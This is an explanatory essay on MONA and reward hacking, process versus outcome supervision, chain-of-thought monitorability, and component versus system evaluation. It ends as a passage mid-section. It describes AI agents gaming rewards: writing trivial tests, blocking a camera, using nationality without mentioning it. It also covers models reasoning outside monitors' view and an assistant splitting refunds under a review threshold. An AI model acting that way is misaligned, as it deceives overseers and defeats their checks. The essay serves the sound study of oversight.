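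## Training each step on an overseer's approval

Even when every step has its own reward, ordinary reinforcement learning also credits earlier steps for later rewards, so a model may learn to take an early step only because it makes a later reward easier to get. Designers usually want this, but it becomes a problem when the later reward is flawed and the early step makes the flaw easier to exploit.

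At the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, Farquhar and colleagues presented *Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval* (MONA), a method that removes this link. Training reinforces each action only by its own immediate reward. An overseer, either a person or an AI model, adds to that reward a forecast of how useful the action will be later.

### The same rewards, with and without the future

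At step $t$, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action $a_t$ with the highest value of

$$r(s_t, a_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{k-t}\, r(s_k, a_k)\right]$$

MONA drops the sum over later steps and favours the action with the highest value of

$$r^I(s_t, a_t) + r^A(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the ordinary reward for the step, and $r^A$ is the *approval*, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects.

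Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and gets a reward for each. Thorough tests and easy tests are both correct, so both earn 0.1. The agent's program would pass 60 per cent of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones:

| Tests | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the program | Total under ordinary training | Total under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
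| Easy | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Ordinary training pushes the agent towards easy tests. MONA gives it no reason to prefer them, so any approval for thorough tests would make it prefer those instead. Under ordinary training, that approval would have to exceed 0.4 to have the same effect.

The training program changes little. It collects trajectories as usual, cuts them into one-step episodes, adds the overseer's approval to each, and then applies the standard updates.

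In their summary of the work, Farquhar and colleagues say that most of the foresight in ordinary training comes from optimisation, which can find strategies that nobody thought of. In MONA, all of it comes from the reward, so the agent learns to pursue long-term plans only where the overseer can see why they are worthwhile. To forecast the results of an action, the overseer can use the agent's explanation, run a prediction market or commission a research project, but can't wait to see what happens. Rohin Shah, the paper's senior author, would make a small exception for agents that use a computer, and let the overseer see the immediate result of a click.

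### Hacks that take more than one step

Farquhar and colleagues divide reward hacking into two kinds. *Single-step reward hacking* is one undesired action that gets a high reward, such as a chatbot's flattering reply. *Multi-step reward hacking* is an undesired strategy with a high return that depends on at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Writing easy tests is part of a multi-step hack. The tests earn nothing extra by themselves, and a trivial program passes only because the tests are easy.

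MONA is meant to prevent only multi-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues consider these more dangerous than single-step ones because a long sequence of actions gives the agent more ways to undermine its own evaluation and can lead to situations no human has seen before. Designers can also choose steps small enough to limit the harm any single step could do.

A theorem about incentives supports the method. An agent has a *control incentive* over something if it could get a higher score by controlling that thing directly. To find these incentives, the researcher draws a diagram with an arrow from each event to whatever it influences. The agent has a control incentive over an event exactly when a path of arrows runs from its action, through that event, to a reward that counts toward the agent's score.

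In ordinary training, every later reward counts, so the agent has an incentive to control everything from its action to the end of the episode. In MONA, only the current step's rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control its action's immediate result, reward and approval, but nothing after that.

The agent therefore still has an incentive to make a bad action look good to the overseer. The theorem also assumes that later events don't influence the approval. If the overseer bases the approval on later events, the diagram needs extra arrows, and the agent again has an incentive to control those events.

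### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three environments, with the same feedback for both.

In the first experiment, Google's language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A separate copy of the model scored the tests for correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program was the share of these tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length. The researchers measured the true quality of the programs with held-out tests. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

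In the second environment, the same model handled invented loan applications. It first rewrote each application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A decision earned 1 if it matched the data and −1 if it didn't, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

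The third was a grid of 16 squares with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent should push one box into the hole, and the episode ends when the camera detects a box there. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole and then push in the first. It earns 1 for each box and loses 0.01 for each move, so this hack earns almost 2. The true score is 1 for the first box and −1 for the second, so the hack scores slightly below 0.

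The grid experiment has the most precise results. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, took the final rates for agents with neural networks from the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released:

| Environment | Training | Measured reward | True goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and program | Ordinary | Higher | Low score on held-out tests |
| Tests and program | MONA | Lower | Higher score on held-out tests |
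| Loans | Ordinary | Nearly perfect | Nationality affected decisions |
| Loans | MONA | About 0.4 | Nationality had no clear effect |
| Camera | Ordinary | Higher | 7.7% intended behaviour, 91.5% hacking |
| Camera | MONA | Lower | 99.9% intended behaviour, no hacking |

After about 500 rounds of ordinary training, the programming agent tended to write the same trivial test ten times. When the problem was to sort a list, every test used the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the program returned its input unchanged. The agent trained with MONA called Python's sorting function instead. It had also tried easy tests during training, but the training did not reinforce them. The penalty for length probably encouraged the first agent's hack, since a program that does nothing is shorter than one that sorts.

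In the loan environment, the monitor found almost nothing to penalise under either kind of training. To test whether nationality still affected decisions, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed about the same. The monitor seems to have made little difference. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its score, so that it rewarded references to nationality, and the ordinary agent still used nationality without mentioning it. They suspect that Gemini was reluctant to mention nationality even before training. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that penalties teach models concealment, but the comparison between the two kinds of training still holds.

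The approval in the camera environment came from a policy that already did the task as intended, so the experiment is a good test of the incentives but doesn't test whether a real overseer could supply such approval. One agent started with a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA trained it to stop in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch, so the method can remove the hack as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

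Farquhar and colleagues designed these environments so that hacking would be easy to see. They also built a fourth, in which two agents bid against each other in repeated auctions, and expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but settled on none, so there was nothing for MONA to prevent. These experiments don't show how often ordinary training leads to multi-step hacks in less carefully chosen tasks.

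### When the approval comes from outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues then returned to the loan environment and changed where the approval came from. They gave each rewritten application to a frozen copy of the model, one that training didn't change. The copy made the loan decision, and the reward for that decision became the approval for the rewritten application. Training still reinforced the rewriting step only by the approval for that step.

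The hacking came back. The agent quickly learned to rewrite applications in ways that made the frozen copy consider nationality, and the decisions again changed when an applicant's nationality was changed.

Suppose the frozen copy makes the rewarded decision 70 per cent of the time when it reads a neutral version of the text, and 85 per cent when the text carries some information about nationality. The approval averages 0.4 for the neutral version and 0.7 for the other. An agent that looks only one step ahead will choose the version worth 0.7, because the approval already includes the result of the next step. An overseer who only read the two versions and noticed nothing wrong with either would give them the same score.

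Farquhar and colleagues expected a frozen copy to remove part of the problem, since the agent can't train it to cooperate, but the agent can still exploit the copy's existing habits. Ordinary training began the same way. At first, an untrained copy of the model could do almost as well with the agent's rewritten applications as the agent could. The agent's decisions became clearly better than the copy's only later, which suggests that the agent's two steps had adapted to each other.

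The loan experiments differ as follows:

| Score for the rewritten application | Steps that share credit | Did nationality affect decisions? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model's opinion of the text | Both | Yes |
| An AI model's opinion of the text | Each step alone | No |
| The result of a frozen copy's decision | Each step alone | Yes |

All three versions score every step, so "step-level" describes them equally well. But the term doesn't specify how far back training carries credit or what the score is based on, and whether the agent hacked depended on both.

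This matters for step labels generated automatically from final answers, such as Math-Shepherd's, which Farquhar and colleagues list among the methods that MONA rules out. Such labels may be harmless when the only goal is a right answer, but any flaw in the final check also affects the step labels.

Outcomes can enter the approval to different degrees. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing it, from the safest to the least safe:

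1. The overseer approves an action if it would help with a plan that the overseer could carry out.
2. The overseer forecasts how useful the action will be if the agent carries on from there.
3. The overseer asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulation and uses the result.
5. The agent finishes the task in a simulation and the overseer uses the result.
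6. The agent finishes the task in the real world and the overseer uses the result, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The main experiments used the second method, which Farquhar and colleagues expect to be the right choice in many cases. The frozen copy is an example of the fourth. Even the third has risks. In the loan environment, traders in a prediction market might notice that a rewritten application still revealed the applicant's nationality and correctly forecast a high reward. The overseer would then approve the hack without knowing why the forecast was high. This ranking rests on argument, apart from the experiment with the frozen copy, and nobody has tested all six methods on a realistic task.

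### What the method gives up

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. The standard example is move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Top players took it for a blunder and only later understood that it was brilliant. An overseer scoring moves in advance would have discouraged it. In Go, that would only weaken the agent's play, because the rules define winning exactly. Where the reward may be flawed, the overseer can't tell whether a baffling move is a discovery or a reward hack.

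MONA can still do better than imitating an expert. Suppose the approval for each action equals the expected return if an expert took over straight afterwards. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent choosing the best action by this standard does at least as well as the expert from every state, and perfectly if the expert is perfect. But these results concern the measured reward, including its flaws. They also assume that approval equals the true average result of letting someone else finish the task, which the frozen copy estimated. The theorem shows that MONA can be powerful, but not that the same version is safe.

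Designers can also compromise by crediting each action for results over the next few steps. In the camera environment, longer horizons made hacking more common but helped the agent finish the task when the approval was noisy. The effect of a longer horizon isn't always so regular. In one small example in the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead happens to take a path worth 91, while one that looks two steps ahead takes a path worth −91.

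MONA does not discourage hacks that take a single step. The programming agent sometimes wrote a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer, which takes only one step once the tests exist. The penalty for length kept this from being the best strategy. Each step therefore has to be small enough for the overseer to judge. Nobody knows how small that would be for an agent much more capable than its overseer.

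The overseer may also approve actions that only look useful. A reader of the authors' summary raised this concern about an agent that takes a very large number of small actions on a computer, each scored by AI judges. Shah replied that occasional mistakes should make such an agent inefficient rather than useless. For example, if the overseer wrongly approves a click on a restaurant's menu, the next approved action will be to go back. Caleb Biddulph, another author, added that a person is easier to fool about the result of a task lasting weeks than about a single step. Both replies are plausible for agents of modest ability but less reassuring for an agent that can mislead its judges on purpose.

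Because of these drawbacks, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025 and suggested better monitoring instead. They saw MONA as preparation for systems whose hacks people could no longer detect.

### Hugh, Arthur and the critics

The idea goes back to Paul Christiano's *Approval directed agents* (2014), which imagines an overseer named Hugh and an agent named Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur has no other goal. If he plays chess, he makes the moves that Hugh would think are good, which may not be the best ones.

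The less capable of the two therefore limits the quality of Arthur's decisions. Christiano gave several reasons why the decisions might still be good enough. Most of Hugh's ratings are hypothetical, so he can "think" about each decision for far longer than would be practical if he made it himself. He can also rate very small decisions, such as which lines of play a chess program should explore, and billions of these could add up to a system much smarter than Hugh. One approval-directed agent could also help oversee the next.

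Christiano's main argument for safety was that mistakes would do limited damage. If the overseer is bored and rates actions carelessly, the agent behaves carelessly too. By contrast, an agent with a slightly wrong goal might pursue it with all its ability and hide the problem from its users.

The overseer needs to choose the scale of the ratings carefully, though. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh gives −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating falls to about −9, so Arthur doesn't drive.

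MONA is stricter than this proposal in one respect. Christiano allowed Hugh to use hindsight in his ratings, and MONA forbids it. The experiment with the frozen copy supports the stricter rule, at least in the loan environment.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo criticised this kind of training in 2020, arguing first that judging actions in advance is much harder than judging results. AlphaGo's designers needed only a rule for deciding who had won, whereas an overseer scoring each move would have had to understand the game better than the program did.

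Ngo also argued that short-sighted training doesn't produce short-sighted thinking. If the overseer approves of actions because they help with a distant goal, an agent that plans for that goal will be good at predicting what the overseer approves of. He made the point precisely by turning any approval function $M$ into an ordinary reward:

$$R(s, a, s') = M(s, a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s', a')$$

Suppose an action has an approval of 5, the best action at the next step has an approval of 4, and $\gamma = 1$. The converted reward for the first action is 5 − 4 = 1. An ordinary learner adds the 4 still to come and gets 5, the same as the approval. Training on approval and ordinary training on the converted reward therefore favour the same actions.

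Ngo's conversion is consistent with the experiments, because Farquhar and colleagues kept the rewards the same and changed how far credit reached, while Ngo changes the rewards to make up for that difference. His conversion shows that the safety of one-step training depends entirely on what earns approval. The frozen copy led to the same conclusion.

His third objection was that forecasting may expose the overseer to manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer has to predict where the story is going. If the agent is building up to persuasive propaganda, an overseer who predicts it in enough detail may be persuaded by it. A rougher forecast would avoid this, but Ngo doubted that rough forecasts could train an agent to do anything difficult. In the loan environment, a very rough forecast was enough because the monitor checked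 only for references to nationality. But that task was easy, and the agent also received a direct reward for its final decision.

Shah replied to Ngo at the time that small errors in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour but small errors in approval probably won't, which is close to Christiano's argument. He agreed that the trained agent might still think about the long term. Farquhar and colleagues accept this as a limitation of MONA. An agent's goals may differ from its reward, and an agent with its own long-term goals could take a single step that commits its future self to them. MONA wouldn't reinforce that step for its later benefits, but it can't rule the step out.

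### Follow-up work

MONA's core team has moved on to other projects, and few others have published tests of the method. Heath repackaged the code for the camera environment and reran the simplest version of the experiment. For the neural-network agents, he confirmed the published contrast from the released data, without retraining them at full length.

His new contribution was to replace the perfect approval with a learned one. He trained one classifier to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and another to predict whether it would lead to hacking. The approval was the first probability minus the second. An action with a 60 per cent chance of leading to the intended behaviour and a 10 per cent chance of hacking would get an approval of 0.5.

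The best agent trained this way never hacked, but it showed the intended behaviour only 11.9 per cent of the time, compared with 99.9 per cent with perfect approval. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, while the original agents had about a million, and he ran most settings only once. As he points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. The result is therefore weak evidence on whether learned approval is safe, and longer training could lead to either competence or hacking. His second classifier also needs examples labelled as hacks, which is a significant limitation because MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't recognise them.

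Steven Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, returned to Christiano's original idea. Byrnes doubts iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the training scheme that Christiano later developed for it, but thinks the idea may be worth saving. Following the researcher Abram Demski, he contrasts two agents. The first tries to get a high rating from its overseer in the future, so it may gain from deceiving or brainwashing the overseer. The second judges each plan by what the overseer would think of it now, and the overseer would reject a plan to brainwash them. MONA's incentive theorem does not rule out the first kind of agent within a single step, since the agent can still gain by misleading whoever provides the approval.

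Byrnes finds a human parallel in people who take pride in their honesty. Someone who admires an honest friend would usually like that friend's approval, but wouldn't want to get it by lying, because the friend would be appalled by the plan. This suggests that a capable mind can choose plans this way at least some of the time. An AI would need a learned stand-in for the overseer, because it would consider too many plans for a person to check. Byrnes sees two unsolved problems. The stand-in's judgements may differ from the real overseer's, and a stand-in limited to the overseer's knowledge can't assess a plan that depends on science the overseer has never heard of.

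## Is supervising the process safer than supervising the result?

MONA is one version of a broader idea that AI systems are safer when people train them on how they do a task rather than on the results they get. Three sources from 2022 and 2023 each give a different argument for it.

Ought argued that nobody can write down an objective that rules out every side effect people would object to if they understood it. Designers therefore use a proxy and reward results that seem good, but a capable enough system will corrupt sensors or institutions if that is the easiest way to make results seem good. Ought instead proposed building systems from components whose roles people understand, and training each component on how well it fills its role.

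Uesato and colleagues examined incentives with their example of an assistant that steers its users' preferences. If users rate each action instead of their overall satisfaction, and each rating rewards only the action rated, a later change in their preferences can't affect the reward for the action that caused it. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the results of Lightman and colleagues, argued that step rewards directly train a model to reason in ways that people endorse.

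Together, these arguments depend on five premises:

1. Overseers can judge a step better than a distant result.
2. Sound steps add up to a sound result.
3. The steps a model writes are the ones it relies on.
4. Rewarding steps doesn't merely teach the model to make them look good.
5. The loss of performance is bearable.

### Can overseers judge a step better than a distant result?

People often trust that something will work before they have seen the result. In Ought's example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold. When a policy's effects take thirty years to appear, even a mediocre judgement of the steps is more useful than measuring the result too late.

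But some good judgements are hard to break into steps. Recchia and colleagues give the example of AI systems that debate in front of a judge. One system has to name the most likely next word in a document and defend its choice. It may recognise the right word from patterns it can't explain, while another word is easier to defend. Training it to win the debate could then teach it to choose the wrong word. An overseer who grades reasons could cause the same problem in any task where pattern recognition works better than explicit reasoning. In this task the result is easier to judge than the reasoning, since anyone can look up the next word.

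Overseers can get help from AI. Recchia and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which critiques written by a language model helped people find about 50 per cent more flaws in summaries. They note that the tasks were fairly simple, and that even experts often find it difficult to check AI-written solutions. In Hard2Verify, weaker AI graders accepted nearly every step of olympiad-level proofs. The premise is therefore true only for some tasks, and is most plausible when results are slow to arrive and the reasoning is explicit.

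### When reasonable steps add up to harm

Each step of a valid proof follows from earlier ones, so someone who has checked every step can trust the conclusion. Checking each step of a plan doesn't give the same assurance, because one step may be reasonable only under a condition that another step removes.

Suppose a hospital has three backups for a power cut: a main generator, a spare generator and a contract for a rented one. Each fails one time in ten, independently of the others, so all three fail in one power cut in 1,000. An AI agent with instructions to save money sends three proposals to three managers:

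| Proposal | Reason given | Chance that every backup fails, if only this proposal goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the rental contract | The hospital owns two generators | 1 in 100 |
| Sell the spare generator | The main generator and the rental contract remain | 1 in 100 |
| Test the main generator less often, which doubles its chance of failing | The hospital has two other backups | 1 in 500 |

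Every reason is true when the agent writes it, and each manager might sensibly approve. If all three approve, the hospital is left with one poorly tested generator and has no power in one out of every five power cuts.

An overseer who saw all three proposals would probably notice. But an overseer can spot some hazards from a single step, as long as they know what happened earlier. *SafeBranch* (2026), a study of AI agents that act in physical or simulated environments, treats success at a task as a property of the whole trajectory, but safety as dependent on the agent's choices at a few steps. In one of its tasks, the agent must wipe a plate before putting a peach on it, and close the fridge after taking food out. Walking away from the fridge is fine unless the agent has left it open.

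Knowing the history doesn't help as much when the harm comes from many small risks. Suppose an overseer approves any step that adds at most a 0.1 per cent chance of disaster. A plan with 200 such steps can have an 18 per cent chance of disaster, even if the overseer applies the rule correctly every time. To keep the total under 1 per cent, the overseer would have to limit each step to about 0.005 per cent, which is far too small to estimate for most decisions. In a related problem, which researchers call *obfuscated arguments*, an argument has so many steps that nobody can find the flawed one.

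The overseer could instead forecast the outcome of the whole plan and reject steps that lead to a bad one. This would work for the hospital, but it requires judging a distant result, which supervising steps was meant to avoid. The more an overseer does to prevent steps from adding up to harm, the less the method benefits from steps being easier to judge.

A better defence is that step rewards don't encourage the agent to look for harmful combinations. Training that rewards the agent for the total money saved reinforces all three proposals together, because they save the most and the next power cut may be years away. With step rewards like MONA's, the agent gains nothing from making the proposals work together.

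The steps can still add up to harm by accident, since each proposal saves money and looks sensible. An agent that already had a harmful goal could also assemble such a plan deliberately. Uesato and colleagues mention that innocuous-looking decisions can have large effects in aggregate, but they use this to argue against relying on people to detect tampering in outcome-trained systems. It is equally a problem for people who approve individual steps. Except in proofs, sound steps don't guarantee a sound result, so the safety argument has to depend on the weaker claim about incentives.

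### Does a model use the reasoning it writes?

An overseer who reads a model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought* (CoT), learns about the model's plans only if that reasoning reflects what the model is doing. Otherwise, the overseer is "reading a story while the actual computation runs elsewhere" (*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, 2026).

On hard problems, there is good reason to expect a model's written reasoning to match the process that produces its answer. An ordinary language model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do one after another before it outputs a token. If it writes down an intermediate result, it can read the result back and continue from there. A long enough calculation therefore requires the model to write down something it uses.

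Tests on real models partly support this. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors that could read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only the model's actions. Leading models were generally, but not perfectly, *monitorable*, meaning that a monitor could tell what they were doing. Longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor.

The written reasoning can also fail to match the answer. *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes a model that sometimes concluded in its reasoning that it had enough evidence to answer a question, then refused on the grounds that it had found nothing relevant. Uesato and colleagues warned in 2022 that most of a model's reasoning may happen in its activations, whatever it writes.

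#### How much models can do silently

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI, November 2026) examined two abilities that could make this worse: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the written reasoning looks like. It found that models could do more without written reasoning if they had a lower *perplexity* after their initial training on text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 10 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Some architecture changes also helped models reason without writing, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written data could increase their control over the written reasoning.

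*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that a loss of monitorability could be a side effect of ordinary progress, because lower perplexity is one of the main things developers aim for. draganover asks every leading developer to publish how perplexity and monitorability are related in its own models, as OpenAI has done. The post also cites a report that OpenAI's Astra model is a *looped* transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times and so can do a longer calculation before it has to write anything.

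Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers say Astra reasons less in visible text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), which OpenAI's chief scientist co-signed, had asked developers to report such changes. It called reading the chain of thought a promising but possibly fragile method of oversight. By December 2026 there was evidence of this fragility. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening in its pre-release tests. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), who give the full results in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, found that some of these properties were weakening faster than they had expected.

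Most of this evidence concerns what models *can* do without writing out their reasoning. A model that could solve the problem about Maya's pencils this way may still work it out in the text, and Wang and colleagues call their two measures imperfect proxies. But for a growing set of tasks, models no longer need to write their reasoning down, and on those tasks an overseer has less reason to believe that the text produced the answer.

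#### When it matters, and when it doesn't

Ought's modular systems avoid part of the problem. In its example of a question-answering system, one network writes search queries, another picks relevant extracts and a third summarises them, each trained separately. The third network receives only text, so an overseer can read everything that passes between the components, though not what happens inside them.

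Joint training removes this benefit. The game-playing program MuZero has a component that looks like a model of the game, because it maps a state and an action to the next state. But Ought points out that MuZero's components learn together to earn a high reward, so this one doesn't need to represent the game in a way people could interpret.

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether a model's written reasoning matches its computation. A valid proof is valid however the model found it, and selling a generator has the same effect whatever the agent's reasons were. The match matters when an overseer reads the reasoning to learn why a model acted or what it intends to do next, which is the most important use for detecting deception.

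### Good steps and good-looking steps

An overseer's approval of a step is also a proxy, so Ought's objection to supervising results applies to supervising steps too. An overseer can approve a step that only seems good, and models have already learned to split their work into trivial steps when that earned a higher reward. The usual defence of supervising steps, which Biddulph gives, is that people are harder to fool about a single step than about a long project.

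OpenAI has changed its position on rewarding reasoning since 2023. It now aims not to grade chains of thought during reinforcement learning, because training pressure can make written reasoning less informative. When it discovered that it had accidentally graded the reasoning of several GPT-5 models, it found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly accepted this, saying that the evidence removed 80 per cent of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

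The old and new positions conflict less than they seem to. In 2023 the steps were parts of a maths solution written for people to read, and the aim was to make every step correct. Newer reasoning models write a private draft before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* explains that reinforcement learning teaches them to treat the draft as a place where they can think anything without being punished. Overseers value the draft as evidence, and rewarding models for drafts that look good would make that evidence unreliable.

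Designers can therefore supervise a model's actions and the explanations it gives to users without supervising its draft reasoning. People still rate individual actions, so this approach keeps the advantage that Uesato and colleagues described, but it gives up OpenAI's original hope of training the reasoning itself.

A different kind of training might save some of that hope. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) trains the chain of thought to carry as much information as possible about the model's output, rather than to please an overseer. The method restored much of the monitorability of models that had lost it. It also helped monitors predict the safety-related behaviour of models with unimpaired monitorability on three benchmarks.

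Whether supervising the process is safer depends heavily on what the reward measures. To fix the unjustified refusals, *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs* added a reward for reasoning that supports the final decision to answer or refuse. A model can earn this reward by making its decision fit its reasoning, as the designers want, or by making up reasoning to fit a decision it would have made anyway.

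### Is the loss of performance bearable?

An *alignment tax* is the performance that developers give up by using a safer method. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI reported a negative tax in maths, because the process reward model picked right answers more often than the outcome reward model. But both reward models were choosing among finished solutions. When Uesato and colleagues used reward models to train other models, the share of wrong answers was almost the same: 12.9 per cent with step labels and 12.7 per cent with outcome labels. OpenAI acknowledged that nobody knew whether its result would hold outside maths, and the later comparison across 14 subjects found no general advantage for step labels.

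Ought itself gives the best reason to expect that supervising the process will make systems perform worse. Developers can almost always improve a system made of understandable components on any single measure by training all the components together, but the components then gradually lose their separate meanings. In computer vision and language processing, end-to-end systems replaced more structured ones because they worked much better. Overseers also discourage good ideas that they don't recognise, such as AlphaGo's move 37, so the loss in performance may grow as models become more capable. Palandye and colleagues warn that step feedback can lead to unstable training and needlessly long reasoning unless designers combine it with a constraint on the whole.

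Supervising the process puts a system at the least disadvantage where results aren't available, because no outcome-trained system can compete there. Modular systems can also be cheaper if many products share a component, such as one vision network for several kinds of robot. The two kinds of supervision can also be combined. Ought describes a search engine that judges each page by answering separate questions, such as whether the author is an expert, and uses user ratings only to weight the answers. Ought expects that a world of systems like this, with small amounts of outcome-based training, would probably be safe enough. This is a guess, and commercial pressure favors more outcome-based training, because an engineer who has let user ratings set the weights can usually get a better score by letting them adjust the answers as well.

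### The case for checking results

People usually care about the result. A patient wants to recover, and is unlikely to accept a worse treatment because its designers used a more understandable method. A result can also be easier to trust than the process that produced it. A program can check a proof regardless of whether the model's chain of thought reflected its computation or its output was optimized to impress people.

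Checking the result can even catch harm that step-by-step approval misses because it comes from the combined effect of the steps. An inspector can count the hospital's generators and see that only one is left, without waiting for a power cut.

Training on results can also teach a model to check steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies models that write out a check of a solution before giving a verdict, with a reward only for the right verdict. Let $Z$ be the written check, $D$ whether the solution's answer is right, and $Y$ which of its steps are right. In simplified form, the argument uses the inequality

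$$I(Z; Y) \geq I(Z; D) - H(D \mid Y)$$

Here $I$ is the amount of information that one thing gives about another, and $H(D \mid Y)$ is how uncertain the answer remains once the steps are known. In maths, knowing which steps are right nearly settles whether the answer is right, so this uncertainty might be only 0.1 bits. A check that gives 0.9 bits of information about the answer must then give at least 0.8 bits about the steps. If the uncertainty were 0.9 bits, a check that gives 0.9 bits about the answer could give no information about the steps.

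Uesato and colleagues expect the connection between good process and good results to be weaker outside maths, where bad behaviour such as manipulating users can lead to better-rated results. Developers can look for such behaviour and penalise it. Each time they do, the measure of results improves, but they may be removing the cases that are easy to notice and leaving the subtle ones.

### When each argument works

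Supervising results is safer when the check covers everything people care about, finishes before the result can do damage, and can't be tampered with by the model. Checking a proof of a clearly stated theorem by computer meets these conditions. Checking the hospital's annual savings doesn't, because the savings leave out the risk of losing power.

Supervising the process is safer when overseers understand each step in light of the earlier ones and base their approval on their own judgement, not on the outcome. Someone must also track the total risk across steps, unless each possible harm would come from a single step. If overseers rely on the model's written reasoning, the task must be hard enough that the model needs to write its reasoning down, and training must not reward that reasoning for looking good. Developers must also accept any loss of performance. Ought's example of a literature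 review on iron supplements comes close to meeting these conditions. A person can check how the system searched for studies, whether each study was a randomised trial and why the system excluded any of them, while the supplements' effect on one reader may never be clear.

Some tasks, such as a maths problem with a known answer and a short solution, meet both sets of conditions, and developers can supervise both the process and the result. A plan that takes years, from an agent much more capable than its overseers, may meet neither. The overseers can't follow the steps, the agent may not need to write down its reasons, and the result arrives too late to correct.

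## Testing components or testing the system

Three money-saving proposals each looked sensible to the manager who approved it, but together they left a hospital with one unreliable generator. The parts of an AI product can also combine badly, even if every part has passed its own tests. *Component evaluation* means testing a part by itself, and *system evaluation* means testing the assembled product in the conditions where people will use it.

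### One assistant, tested both ways

Suppose an online shop has an AI assistant that answers customers' emails. A language model reads each email, writes a reply and decides which tools to use. The tools can look up orders and issue refunds. A filter blocks emails that look fraudulent and replies that reveal another customer's details, and a human reviewer has to approve every refund over £100.

The developer evaluates the components by grading the model's replies to sample emails, running the filter on messages that people have already labelled, checking that the refund tool pays the right amounts, and slipping false claims into the reviewer's queue. Testers evaluate the system by writing to the shop as customers, then checking where the money and data went.

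A customer asks for refunds on three £80 items but sends back an empty box. The model has instructions to refund items as soon as a parcel arrives, so it calls the refund tool once for each item. Each refund is below £100, so the reviewer never sees the £240 claim. The model followed its instructions, the tool paid the right amounts, and the email contained nothing for the filter to block. Only a test of the whole assistant would reveal the gap, and only if the tester tried returning several items at once.

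### Accidents without a failed part

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argues that many accidents happen this way, with every component doing what its designers asked of it. An example in Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The lander's legs unfolded during the descent, and the jolt made the touchdown sensors send a brief signal, as was normal. The software treated this signal as a landing, as its requirements allowed, and shut down the engines about 40 metres above the surface. The lander sent back no data from the last part of its descent, so this is the investigators' most likely explanation rather than a confirmed one.

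More reliable parts wouldn't have saved the lander, because a better sensor would also have registered the jolt. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system. An inspector can judge whether a valve is reliable, but can't tell from the valve alone whether the nuclear power station is safe.

Leveson therefore advises designers to start with constraints on the whole system, such as "the engines must run until the lander is on the ground", and work out which interactions could violate them. In the online shop, the constraint might be that no customer gets back more than £100 without a review. Designers can then see that the limit should apply to a customer's total refunds rather than to each refund.

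A system can also be safe even if one of its components is faulty. If the refund tool crashes half the time, customers will complain, but the crashes won't give anyone money they aren't owed.

### Two safe agents, one unsafe pair

A property is *compositional* if the whole has it whenever every part has it. "Contains no peanuts" is a compositional property of meals, because a meal made of peanut-free dishes is peanut-free. "Costs less than £10" isn't, because two £6 dishes cost £12.

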